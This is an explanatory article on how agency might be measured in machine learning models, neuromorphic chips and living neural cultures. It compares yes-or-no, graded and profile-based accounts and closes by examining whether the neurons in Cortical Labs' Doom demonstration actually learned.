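# Measuring degrees of agency in machine learning models, neuromorphic chips and living neural cultures

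## Agency and the three kinds of system to be measured

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal through its own actions. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists use the word for things as different as a swimming bacterium, a person signing a contract and a program that plays chess. They disagree about where agency begins and whether some systems have more of it than others.

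Researchers now want to measure agency in three kinds of system that have little in common physically. Machine learning models are software. Neuromorphic chips are electronic devices built to imitate features of neurons and the synapses that connect them. Neural cultures are living neurons grown outside a body, either in a flat layer or as a small clump called an organoid. A common measure would have to work on both silicon and living cells. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They hold that two systems with the same informational properties deserve the same descriptive vocabulary whatever their substrate (the material they run on), and add that this does not make the two morally equal. Kagan works at Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells computers containing living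 neurons, and so has a commercial interest in how people describe such machines.

### A four-part account of agency

Many definitions of an agent are very permissive. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook counts as an agent whatever we can regard as sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as motors or limbs, to change them. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most such definitions rely on words like "action" and "goal" that themselves need defining. They derived three conditions for agency from what the definitions share, which is a system doing something by itself according to some goal or norm. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues split the last condition into two, making four.

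An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a line drawn for an observer's convenience is not enough. A living cell produces its own membrane and keeps repairing it, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them that way.

An agent is also the source of its own action. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weak version of this idea, in which an agent repeatedly alters the conditions of its own exchange with the environment, as a person diving off a cliff does by pushing off. They don't require the agent to supply the energy, since a gliding bird supplies very little and still steers. Statistics on who influences whom also have trouble identifying the source of an action, because the diver and a person falling off the cliff move in nearly the same way after the first split second.

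The system must also have a goal or norm that it can fail to meet. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, so it does not meet this condition. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they are not actions, because no norm applies to them. Finally, the system must adjust its outputs to its inputs in a way that serves the goal.

A bacterium swimming toward food meets every criterion, because it changes how its flagella rotate and thereby keeps its own metabolism going. A kitten warmed by its mother does not, because although the warmth serves a norm of the kitten's own body, the mother is the one acting.

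### Why people disagree about the thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 °C turns a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Abel and colleagues use the thermostat to illustrate the four-part account, and on a relaxed reading it meets all four conditions, because it has a casing, operates the switch, has a set temperature, and switches according to its sensor's readings.

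A thermostat fails a stricter definition of agency, mainly because of its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues require the goal to be a norm that comes from the system's own organisation, so that failing to meet it puts that organisation at risk. A person chose the thermostat's 20 °C setting, and a cold room does not harm the device. The definition could include non-living systems that sustain their own organisation, but no household thermostat comes close to doing that. It also raises doubts about whether a neural culture that plays a video game is an agent, because the cells maintain themselves, with help, but the programmer decides what counts as a point.

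Kagan and colleagues reject the thermostat for another reason. They argue that it merely reacts and has no internal dynamics for weighing possible actions against each other, and they say this even of modern thermostats that predict temperature changes. They also appeal to the intuition that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent. That intuition is some evidence of how people use the word, but it is little evidence about mechanisms.

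Another problem is that goals are very easy to attribute. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 °C can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C. A rock can equally be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Some extra principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones, which is part of why they think any attribution of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices about boundaries, causes, goals and relevant changes. Everyone in this dispute agrees about how the thermostat works, but they disagree about whose goal counts and how much has to happen between input and output.

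### State, rule, adaptation and learning

What happens between a system's input and output can at least be inspected. Kagan and colleagues rank systems by whether they have no memory, memory with a fixed rule, or a rule that changes with their own activity. A system's state is the set of internal variables that carry traces of past input. Its transformation rule turns input and state into output. Adaptation is a change in that rule caused by the system's own past activity.

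The table illustrates the differences with the outputs of four amplifier designs. Each starts with a gain of 2, meaning that it doubles its input, and receives the number 3 four times in a row.

| Design | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain fixed at 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain fixed at 2, with half the previous input added before doubling | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gain drops after each output by a tenth of that output | 6 | 4.2 | 2.94 | 2.06 |
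| Gain shifts after each output by a tenth of the gap between that output and 3 | 6 | 5.1 | 4.47 | 4.03 |

The amplifier in the top row has no state and does not adapt. The next one has a state, its previous input, so an input of 3 can produce an output of 6 or 9 even though the rule doesn't change. The amplifiers in the two lower rows change their gain in response to their own output.

Feeding both amplifiers a single 0 and then another 3 separates memory from adaptation in this example. The amplifier that stores its previous input outputs 6 again, because its stored value is now 0. The one whose gain drops outputs about 1.44, because an output of 0 leaves the gain unchanged. Memory and adaptation are usually harder to tell apart in real systems, where a state that fades slowly can look much like a changed rule. A critic could also argue that the gain is just another stored number, and that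 the rule for updating it never changes.

Learning is adaptation that improves performance on a task. If the task is to hold the output at 3, the amplifier in the bottom row learns, because its output keeps getting closer to 3. The amplifier above it adapts but doesn't learn, because its output passes 3 and keeps falling. Kagan and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "adaptivity" for a spontaneous adjustment of internal dynamics and reserving "learning" for changes that come from rewards or from optimisation toward a goal.

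### Three kinds of system

An artificial neural network is a long calculation. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Large models have billions of weights. During training, an algorithm scores the network's output, works out how each weight affected the score and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Most models then run with their weights frozen. A chatbot can still respond to something the user wrote ten minutes ago because the software feeds the earlier text back in with every new message. The system therefore carries state even though its weights stay the same. An observer with full access can record every weight and intermediate value, and can rerun the calculation from an identical starting point. Outsiders who use a company's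 model over the internet usually see only its inputs and outputs.

Neuromorphic hardware builds some of this into physical circuits. Many such chips send brief pulses, or spikes, between artificial neurons, and store the strength of each connection close to the circuit that uses it. One candidate for storing that strength is the memristor, a circuit element whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received. In the idealised memristor that Kagan and colleagues model, an internal variable running from 0 to 1 sets the resistance between a high and a low limit, and relaxes back when the voltage stops. If the limits are 1,000 and 100 ohms, a device halfway along has a resistance of 550 ohms, and one volt drives about 1.8 milliamps through it, up from 1 milliamp at the start. A neuromorphic chip learns when engineers load connection strengths that they trained elsewhere,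 or when circuits on the chip adjust each strength according to the spikes passing through. An observer can record voltages, currents and spike times, and on digital designs the stored strengths as well. Analogue devices are harder to read, because two memristors of the same design can behave differently and measuring one can shift its resistance.

To make a neural culture for the CL1, the machine that Cortical Labs sells, technicians reprogram skin or blood cells from adult donors into stem cells and turn those into neurons of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain (Jacobs, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*). The neurons grow over a grid of electrodes that can stimulate them and record their activity. Other cultures are three-dimensional. The review *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) compares the CL1 with FinalSpark's platform, which keeps small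 spheres of neurons on electrode arrays. When a culture learns, the connections between its cells presumably strengthen, weaken, form or disappear, but electrodes do not measure those changes directly.

An observer of a CL1 gets a list of spikes, each with an electrode number and a time. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the machine has about 800,000 neurons and 64 electrodes, of which 60 are usable. There are therefore more than 13,000 neurons per usable electrode, so most of the culture's activity goes unrecorded. The number of cells is also uncertain. ENTER.CO's *Primer computador biológico utilizando neuronas humanas, no es ficción*, citing The Straits Times, reports at least 200,000 per unit. Nobody can rerun a culture from an identical starting point, because the cells change between runs.

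A culture also needs software before it can do a task. An encoder turns the task into patterns of stimulation, and a decoder turns the recorded spikes into actions. If those actions change what the encoder sends next, the system is a closed loop. The software may do some of the work that observers credit to the cells. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a warning from the documentation that accompanied Cortical Labs' video of neurons playing the shooting game Doom. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote it, said that his decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that the conventional software was learning to choose the moves. Cole included settings that let others check whether the cells matter at all.

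Some projects combine two of these substrates. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes Neu-CHiP, a European consortium that links living cortical neurons to a spiking neuromorphic chip. Spikes from the chip alter the neurons' firing, and the neurons' output updates the chip's weights.

### Measuring in bits

Weights, currents and spike times come in different units, and information theory offers a common one. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

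H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a friend tosses a fair coin in the next room and always calls out the true result, each call carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, at random, about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains after each call, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. It is 0 bits if the friend ignores the coin and calls at random, but the full 1 bit if the friend always calls the opposite, because a listener who knows the habit can reverse the call.

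The same calculation works for a stimulus and the spikes that follow it, or for a thermostat's reading and the state of the heater. It is symmetrical, however, so you learn as much about the call from the coin as about the coin from the call, and the number alone does not show which caused which. Barandiaran and colleagues add that statistical measures of influence typically assume that the statistics of the process under study stay the same over time. A system that adapts is likely to break that assumption.

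### Why the question has become practical

Software companies now sell "agents", programs that browse the web, write code and send messages. Kagan and colleagues say that AI research and marketing often describe systems as having agency but apply the term inconsistently. They worry that people who infer agency from outward performance will wrongly assign responsibility or moral standing. A buyer who reads "agent" on a product page cannot tell which of the four conditions, if any, the seller has in mind.

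Makers of living-neuron computers use similar language. Cortical Labs says on its home page that neurons it grew on a chip in 2021 "taught themselves how to play Pong". The company put its CL1 computer on sale in March 2025. Jacobs reports that it costs about $35,000, or $20,000 per unit in racks, and that the first batch was 115 machines. The cells last up to six months. Customers can also rent the neurons remotely, which ENTER.CO reports costs $2,200 a month per unit. It also reports that the company has 120 units at its Melbourne site and about 20 paying customers.

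The machine was still on sale in late 2026. Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار.. هل تستأجر الشركات عقلك مستقبلاً؟*, an Arabic newspaper report based on a Nature article, gives a price of about $38,000 and reports about 40 customers, including owners and remote users, and some 4,000 people waiting for access. In August 2026 NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, announced a 20-unit rack on its campus that it runs with Cortical Labs and the data centre operator DayOne. DayOne has discussed expanding to 1,000 units if regulators approve and the tests go well.

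The partners present the rack as a way to expand AI capacity with less electricity. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports Cortical Labs' claim that each unit uses about 25 watts, but the announcement included no performance tests and no comparison of work done per watt. Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder, acknowledges that silicon chips remain much better at the fast, exact arithmetic behind models like ChatGPT. He sees a use for the neurons where data are scarce, such as in training humanoid robots.

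## Choosing the kind of answer: yes or no, a scale, or a profile

Before researchers measure the agency of a chatbot or a dish of neurons, they have to decide whether the answer should be a yes or no, a position on a scale, or a profile that rates several properties separately. A test designed to give one kind of answer can easily produce a number that looks like another kind.

### The case for degrees

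Many systems have only some of the features people expect of an agent. A chess program tries to capture the opponent's queen in thousands of different positions, but somebody has to start the game, and the program has no effect outside the board. Anyone who must answer yes or no to whether the program is an agent has to ignore half of that description.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that yes-or-no verdicts waste information. An account that reserves agency for humans puts a cat and a chess program in the same category, while one that grants agency to virtually every animal and AI system leaves out how a bacterium differs from a person. Regulators may also want to know about such differences. Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, proposes grading or ranking AI systems to judge which are suitable for a particular field, as an alternative to sorting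 them by risk.

Living agents also came about gradually. The first cells arose from chemistry that nobody would call an agent, and every person develops from a fertilised egg. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object to theories in which agency appears once matter crosses some fuzzy biological threshold, because those theories do not explain how agency could emerge from simpler matter. They point to intermediate cases, such as synthetic polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce. A population of these bubbles may pass on variations, but nothing in them anticipates the future and adjusts to it.

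A gradual history is weaker evidence that agency comes in degrees than it seems, because a slow process can end in an abrupt change. For example, water on a stove warms steadily but boils at a particular temperature.

### The case for thresholds

Some conditions are either met or not. An amplifier with a fixed gain and no stored values has no memory, and more power would not give it any. López-Díaz and Gershenson favour gradual emergence, but even they count a system as autonomous only if it regenerates the structures that keep it going. Suppose that molecule A helps to build B, and B helps to build C. If C also helps to build A, the dependence forms a closed loop. Otherwise it is an open chain, however long. Real chemistry can blur the distinction, since C might help only slightly, or only while an experimenter supplies a missing ingredient.

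Definitions that list several necessary conditions also give yes-or-no answers. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the strict form of the three conditions from *Defining Agency* to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. Under such a definition, a model that fails one condition is not an agent, however well it meets the others.

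Another familiar threshold is acting for reasons. Some philosophers hold that this requires understanding, so a system without understanding has no agency at all. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) describes the possible reply that primitive actions need neither reasons nor a mind.

Researchers who study cognition have the same argument. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe two camps. One sees a continuum from a cell following a chemical trail to a person reasoning, because feedback and learning exist in rudimentary form even in very simple systems. The other requires particular architectures or internal representations, and warns that a permissive definition would cover anything that organises itself or responds to its surroundings. The same warning applies to agency, because if a flame and a thermostat both have a little, finding a little in a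 neural culture is not very informative.

Solé and colleagues note that both camps make assumptions about which features matter. They also describe a more experimental approach, in which researchers try the tools of behavioural science on an unfamiliar system to see whether they are useful.

Law needs cut-offs for practical reasons, because a judge cannot rule that a contract is 60% binding. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create or change them by acting. Children are legal persons from birth but generally cannot enter into contracts. Copyright law also has a threshold. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* examines whether AI meets the conception of authorship implicit in that law, and leaves aside the broader debate over whether AI has agency.

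These cut-offs are compatible with an underlying property that comes in degrees. Children's judgement improves over many years, but legislators still have to pick an age at which a person can sign a contract. They can pick a different age for driving, because a threshold depends on its purpose.

### Three meanings of "graded"

People who agree that agency comes in degrees may mean different things by it. They may mean that one system has more of a single property than another, as when one chess program looks twenty moves ahead and another looks only two. They may mean that one system has more of the properties on a list. Or they may be describing their own confidence, as when a biologist is 70% sure that a neural culture is pursuing a goal, which doesn't mean that the culture has 70% of full agency.

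Suppose three laboratories each publish an "agency score" of 0.6. The first tested a neuromorphic chip that kept a motor at its target speed in 60% of trials. The second found that a piece of software met three of five conditions. The third recorded a neural culture and estimated a 0.6 probability that it was pursuing any goal. A reader who sees only the scores will conclude that the three systems are equally agentic.

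The mistake shows up when the laboratories collect more data. The chip's score should settle near its true success rate, which may well be 60%. The culture's score should move toward 0 or 1 if the new recordings are informative, even if the culture has not changed. The software's score will stay at 0.6 unless somebody revises the list or finds a condition the first check missed.

An observer can be more confident that one system is an agent than that another is, even when the first has less agency. Dung counts bacteria as agents in a minimal sense, so someone who accepts that account can be nearly certain that a bacterium has a small amount of agency. Dung also discusses people with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move except to communicate with their eyes. They rate highly on everything in Dung's account except the ability to affect the world directly, but a visitor who failed to notice the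 eye movements might doubt that they were acting at all.

López-Díaz and Gershenson come close to mixing up these meanings in their own measures. Their semantic closure index concerns "interpreters", the parts of a system that link a signal to a consequence. One example would be the machinery that turns a bacterium's detection of sugar into a change in its swimming. The index is

SCI = (weight of the working interpreters that the system maintains itself) / (weight of all its interpreters)

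where a heavier weight means that the system's survival depends more on that part. If a system has three interpreters with weights of 2, 1 and 1, and maintains only the first, its index is 2/4, or 0.5. This is a degree of a property.

López-Díaz and Gershenson then generalise the index into a "closure evidence profile", a list of numbers that also run from 0 to 1. Each number rates the evidence that one particular structure matters to the system and that the system regenerates it without a continuing outside supply. A 0.5 here describes the strength of the evidence, so a cell that maintains all its interpreters would have a true index of 1 but could have a weak profile because nobody had done the experiments. They advise researchers to publish the whole list, which makes readers less likely to confuse weak evidence with a low index than a single combined number would.

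### When "twice as much" makes sense

Even a number that measures only one thing may support fewer conclusions than it seems to. The numbers on a ranked scale show only order. The runners who finish first and second in a race, for example, could be one second or one hour apart.

An interval scale also makes differences comparable. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C. Ratios still have no meaning, because the zero point is a convention. 20 is twice 10, but 20 °C and 10 °C are 68 °F and 50 °F, and 68 is not twice 50.

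A ratio scale has a zero that means none of the quantity, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length and temperature in kelvin are examples. On the kelvin scale, 20 °C is only about 3.5% higher than 10 °C.

These distinctions matter for the scoring method in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI. Ferreira rates nine baseline elements of agency, such as standing intentions and the ability to choose when to act. Each element scores 1 if fully present, ½ if partial and 0 if absent, and the average becomes a percentage. But "partial" is only a rank between "absent" and "full". Nothing shows that it lies exactly halfway, and somebody else could reasonably count it as ¼. The table shows the effect of that change on two imaginary systems.

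| System | Score if partial = ½ | Score if partial = ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| All nine elements partial | 50% | 25% |
| Four elements full, five absent | 44% | 44% |

The systems swap places in the ranking although nothing about them has changed. These averages summarize a checklist conveniently, but small differences between them mean very little, and a system that scores 60% does not have twice the agency of one that scores 30%.

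Information in bits avoids this problem, because zero bits means no information and 2 bits are twice as much as 1. A thermostat sensor that distinguishes four equally likely temperatures provides 2 bits about the room, and one that distinguishes two provides 1 bit, but few people would say that fitting the better sensor doubles the thermostat's agency. Before treating a ratio of information as a ratio of agency, researchers would have to show that agency rises in proportion to information, and define agency in a way that explains why.

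### Profiles and partial orders

A profile avoids some of these difficulties by leaving the ratings separate. Dung's has five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many situations, despite disturbances. More demanding forms involve working out the value of an action from its expected results.
- Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without someone else's prompt. It is greater when the behaviour comes from learning than when a designer specified it.
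- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another person carrying out the action.
- Planning is the ability to take steps that pay off only later, using connections between steps and results that the system has learned.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

A language model without added tools has neither autonomy nor efficacy on this account, since it runs only when prompted and produces only text. The same model connected to a browser and an email account would have a different profile, so raters have to specify the whole system, not just the model.

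Dung allows the statement "A has more agency than B" only if A rates at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. Under this rule, a cat has more agency than a bacterium. But the rule doesn't place a bacterium above, below or equal to a program that has learned a video game by trial and error. The program has some capacity for planning, which the bacterium lacks, but the bacterium acts on the physical world while the program acts only inside the game. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

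A partial order can leave most pairs of systems unranked. Suppose each of Dung's five dimensions is equally likely to favour either of two systems, independently of the others and with no ties. One system then beats the other on all five only 1 time in 16. Real pairs should be rankable more often, because coarse ratings produce many ties and some abilities tend to occur together.

López-Díaz and Gershenson build a partial order from the organisation of living things. They start with a diagram of a self-maintaining system and delete relations from it. One diagram ranks below another if all its relations also appear in the other. A chemical system that retains traces of its past but cannot maintain itself therefore ranks neither above nor below one that maintains itself but lacks that kind of memory. They call this incomparability "a substantive result, not a defect of the taxonomy".

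López-Díaz and Gershenson derive four conditions from these diagrams. Autonomy means that a system regenerates its own organisation, and goal-directedness means that it favours whatever keeps that organisation viable. Agency, which they define more narrowly than usual, means that the system uses internally produced anticipation to adjust how it interacts with its environment. Open-endedness is the ability to change what counts as a relevant possibility. The four conditions come in this order along the biological route the paper follows, but a machine whose designer chose its goals need not fit anywhere on that route. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore decline to give any system a single agency score.

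### Combining a floor with degrees

A profile can also include a threshold. Dung requires at least minimal goal-directedness for agency. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and knock things over without help, but it would not be an agent because its movements would not be directed at a goal.

Ferreira sets a more demanding minimum, described as "a floor, not a score". To meet it, a system must have all of these five of the nine baseline elements, at least partly: standing intentions, perception of the situation, a judgement of how much the situation matters, selection of behaviour within constraints, and feedback that changes later behaviour. Above the floor, agency is a matter of degree.

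This produces some results that an average alone would not show. Mixed-initiative interaction, a line of research on software that decides when to interrupt its user, covers 61% of Ferreira's baseline, but a system built only from its ideas would not meet the floor because it would lack constrained selection. The belief-desire-intention approach, in which a program stores lasting commitments and acts on them, covers only 44% but meets the floor.

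With a floor, a very small difference can also decide whether a system counts as an agent. Ferreira compares an older kind of chatbot, which keeps nothing between conversations, with a chat assistant that has lasting memory and can use tools. The assistant rates half a point higher on judging what matters and the same on everything else. That raises its average by less than 6 percentage points but moves it from non-agent to agent. Ferreira recommends flagging cases like this, where one debatable rating decides the outcome.

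### Where the published proposals fall

Other researchers have also moved toward profiles. In information systems, a field that studies how people and technology influence each other, *The concept of agency in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Dattathrani and De’, 2022) describes agency in terms of degrees and dimensions. According to the dissertation *Essays on the agency of AI*, earlier approaches in the field either treated people and technology alike or gave people priority, and neither suited software that makes decisions with little human intervention. Dattathrani and De’ apply their dimensions to a technician who uses AI to screen patients for early breast cancer, and argue that the AI influences the work more than traditional technology does. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, also recommends describing agents along several dimensions instead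 of looking for one canonical definition.

Solé and colleagues also place systems in a space, though their subject is cognition. One of their diagrams has axes for spatial, computational and developmental complexity, and includes bacteria, organoids and neurons on a chip. They say that the space "is not metric", so the diagram shows roughly where systems lie relative to each other, but the distances between them can't be used as measurements.

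| Proposal | Form of answer | What it allows a reader to say |
|---|---|---|
| Dung | Five ratings, with a floor | A has more agency than B, if A is higher somewhere and lower nowhere |
| Dattathrani and De’ | Dimensions and degrees | AI has a different kind of influence on a task from people or older tools |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson | Partial order of conditions | A meets a condition that B does not |
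| Ferreira | Floor of five elements, then percentages | A is an agent, and has more or fewer of the listed elements than B |
| Solé and colleagues | Rough position in a space | A and B have similar or different kinds of cognition |
| Kagan and colleagues | Three ranks | A lacks something that agency requires |

Kagan and colleagues rank systems in three classes by memory and adaptation, from Class I (memoryless) to Class III (adaptive). They call this hierarchy "quantifiable", but it gives only the order of the classes, not the size of the differences between them. To detect adaptation, they measure changes in a system's responses, but they state that they "do not seek to quantify adaptivity precisely".

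A system belongs to the highest class that any of its processing reaches, so one adaptive component among a thousand fixed ones is enough for Class III. Under Ferreira's rule, by contrast, a single missing element disqualifies a system. Kagan and colleagues accept that adaptation can have several layers and that higher classes might exist, but they stop at three because a necessary condition does not need more. The ranking therefore cannot distinguish a brain from a small circuit if both are Class III.

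If Kagan and colleagues are right that the condition is necessary, a system in Class I or II is not an agent, but a system in Class III may or may not be one. An amplifier whose gain keeps falling in response to its own output belongs in Class III, although it has no goal. At one point they write that adaptivity "can be regarded as a minimal expression of agency". Taken literally, that would make the condition sufficient and the amplifier a minimal agent. But they state in their abstract that the condition is not sufficient, and the amplifier example supports that position.

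## Deciding where the system begins and ends

A laboratory measuring the agency of a neural culture has to decide whether it is testing the cells alone or together with the electrodes and software around them. The same recording can support different conclusions depending on that choice. Abel and colleagues argue that agency in any system can only be measured relative to a reference frame, which includes this choice of boundary.

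### The four choices in a reference frame

The most obvious choice is where to draw the boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which someone feeling their way across a dark room uses a stick almost as part of their hand, but someone inspecting the stick treats it as an object. Software has the same ambiguity. The computer scientist Nan Jiang considered a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Jiang showed that this choice can change which way of acting counts as best for the agent. For example, if the early layers belong to the environment, the agent can use only the information those layers pass on.

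To identify the source of an action, an observer needs a list of possible causes. Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of variables and their effects on each other. They note that the result depends on which variables the diagram includes. If a diagram contains only a thermostat's sensor, switch and heater, the thermostat looks like the origin of the heating. Adding the person who turns the dial makes the origin much less clear.

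Goals are easy to attribute, as the broken thermostat showed, and watching a system for longer does not settle which goal it has. For example, any robot might value every outcome at zero. All actions would then be equally good to it, so whatever it does is consistent with that hypothesis. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour can rule out such empty answers by preferring simple goals, but their conclusions then depend partly on that preference.

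Finally, an observer has to decide which changes count as adaptation. A program that always makes the same move in the same chess position still makes different moves as the game goes on. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a new response to an old position counts. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. An observer can also redescribe a rule that changes as a larger rule that stays fixed.

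The argument about boundaries is the least surprising of the four, because anyone who measures anything has to choose what to measure. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and say their case does not depend on this argument. The arguments about goals and adaptation are stronger objections to frame-free measurement, since two observers can agree on the boundary, record identical behaviour and still reach opposite conclusions about agency. However, the case so far is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a proof of their claim to future work.

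### Whether a relative property can be objective

In a footnote, Kagan and colleagues reject the argument on the grounds that it makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

A property can be relative to a frame and still be objective, as long as people state the frame. Velocity is one such property. If a passenger walks toward the front of a train moving at 100 km/h, their velocity might be 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Anyone who measures carefully in the same frame will get the same answer.

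The comparison is limited because physicists have a simple rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for agency. But a measurement of agency can be objective without one. A city's population depends on where its boundary is drawn, and no formula converts the population inside the council boundary into the population of the commuter area. Each area still has a definite population, which a census can count correctly or incorrectly.

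The footnote is more persuasive against Abel and colleagues' claim that the choices in a frame are arbitrary. If every frame were as good as any other, a company could make its product count as an agent by choosing generous definitions. Kagan and colleagues also want a measure that could inform ethical judgements, and it would be strange if a system's moral standing changed whenever an observer redrew its boundary.

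The paper's own ranking also depends on where the boundary is drawn. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system sits inside another, as happens in every living thing. It puts the "classical on/off" thermostat in Class I (memoryless) and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II (memory with a fixed rule), although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. Moving the boundary is one way to reconcile the two entries. A simple switch has no memory, but a switch together with the room it heats does, because the room's temperature depends on earlier heating.

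Researchers still disagree about which frames are privileged. Barandiaran and colleagues would favour a boundary that the system produces for itself, such as a cell membrane. Abel and colleagues leave the question open, but mention an approach based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work: choosing the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. These principles can give different boundaries for the same machine. Each neuron in a CL1 maintains its own membrane, but treating the cells and the software as one system may be the best way to predict the machine's next move in a video game.

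### How neurons on a chip played Doom

A demonstration that Cortical Labs published in February 2026 shows how much can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. In the company's video, about 200,000 human neurons on a CL1 control a character in the shooting game Doom. The character explores corridors, shoots at enemies and dies often. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* quotes Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, as calling the neurons' behaviour "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning".

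The neurons don't see the game or press any keys. According to the project's documentation, DOOM Neuron, each cycle of the loop works as follows:

1. The game runs on an ordinary computer and supplies the character's health, ammunition and position, details of up to five enemies and, optionally, an image of the screen.
2. The encoder, an artificial neural network, turns this information into a pulse frequency between 4 and 40 Hz and a current between 1.0 and 2.5 microamps for each of eight electrodes.
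3. The CL1 delivers those pulses to the culture.
4. The neurons fire, and the CL1 counts the spikes in eight groups of electrodes. By default it does this ten times a second.
5. The decoder multiplies the eight counts by adjustable weights and adds up the results to give a score to each of 54 possible actions, such as moving left while shooting.
6. The software picks an action at random, favouring those with high scores, and the game carries it out.

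The system is trained in two ways at once. A standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the encoder and decoder to make actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected. DOOM Neuron, for example, lists a reward of 200 points for killing an enemy. The algorithm cannot adjust the connections between neurons. The cells get separate feedback through the electrodes. Scientific American describes this feedback as predictable signals after right moves and random signals after wrong ones.

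The encoder, the culture and the decoder can therefore all change during training. If the character's scores rise, the system as a whole has learned, but any of the three parts, or some combination of them, could be responsible. The encoder might have found better patterns of stimulation, the decoder might have found a better way to read the spikes, or the neurons might have changed their responses.

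Buntz quotes a comment in the code: "The CL1 device performs NO computation". In the setup it describes, the CL1 passes on stimulation and spike counts while the learning software runs on another computer. A sentence like "the CL1 learned to play Doom" therefore leaves out the cells and the learning software, which could also have done the learning. The comment does not establish what the cells contribute.

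Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* compares the culture to an unreliable game controller. The encoder receives a description of the game and can use eight electrodes to influence seven kinds of action. It could learn which stimulation tends to produce a left turn, much as a person learns to use a controller with a sticky button. The learning would then take place in the encoder rather than in the culture.

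### The developer's answers

Sean Cole, who wrote the code, anticipated the objection that the decoder does all the learning. He explains in *doom-neuron* that he used a linear decoder with zero bias for the footage in the video. A bias is a constant added to an action's score whatever the input is, so a decoder with a bias can learn to prefer shooting, for example, even when there are no spikes. Without a bias, the scores depend entirely on the spike counts.

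To test whether the cells matter, Cole used two ablations, one replacing the spike counts with random numbers and the other replacing them with zeros. He reports that the system learned with real spikes but not in either ablation, and concludes that "the CL1 is doing the learning".

The ablations do not support the conclusion that the culture learned. If eight copper wires replaced the culture, the encoder could learn to put a signal on the third wire whenever an enemy appeared on the left, and the decoder could learn to turn left when it received that signal. Cutting the wires or filling them with noise would then ruin the character's performance, even though the wires had learned nothing. Both ablations test whether the decoder needs its usual signal, so they cannot distinguish a learning culture from a fixed relay.

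The version with zeros is even less informative when the decoder has no bias. Every weight is multiplied by zero, so all 54 actions get the same score and the software picks each about 1.9% of the time. Training cannot change this, so it can't show learning, whatever the neurons are capable of.

Cole's answer about the encoder is more relevant. Cognitive Wonderland quotes him as saying that neurons are not static, and that the same stimulation produces different spikes at different points in training. He also says that the reward still improved after he froze the encoder's weights, so further learning by the encoder cannot have caused that improvement. But he does not say that he also froze the decoder, which could have produced the improvement if it was still training. Cognitive Wonderland adds that he gives no figures, so the effect could be small. Cultures also drift for many reasons other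 than learning, so a change in the neurons' responses counts as learning only if it improves play.

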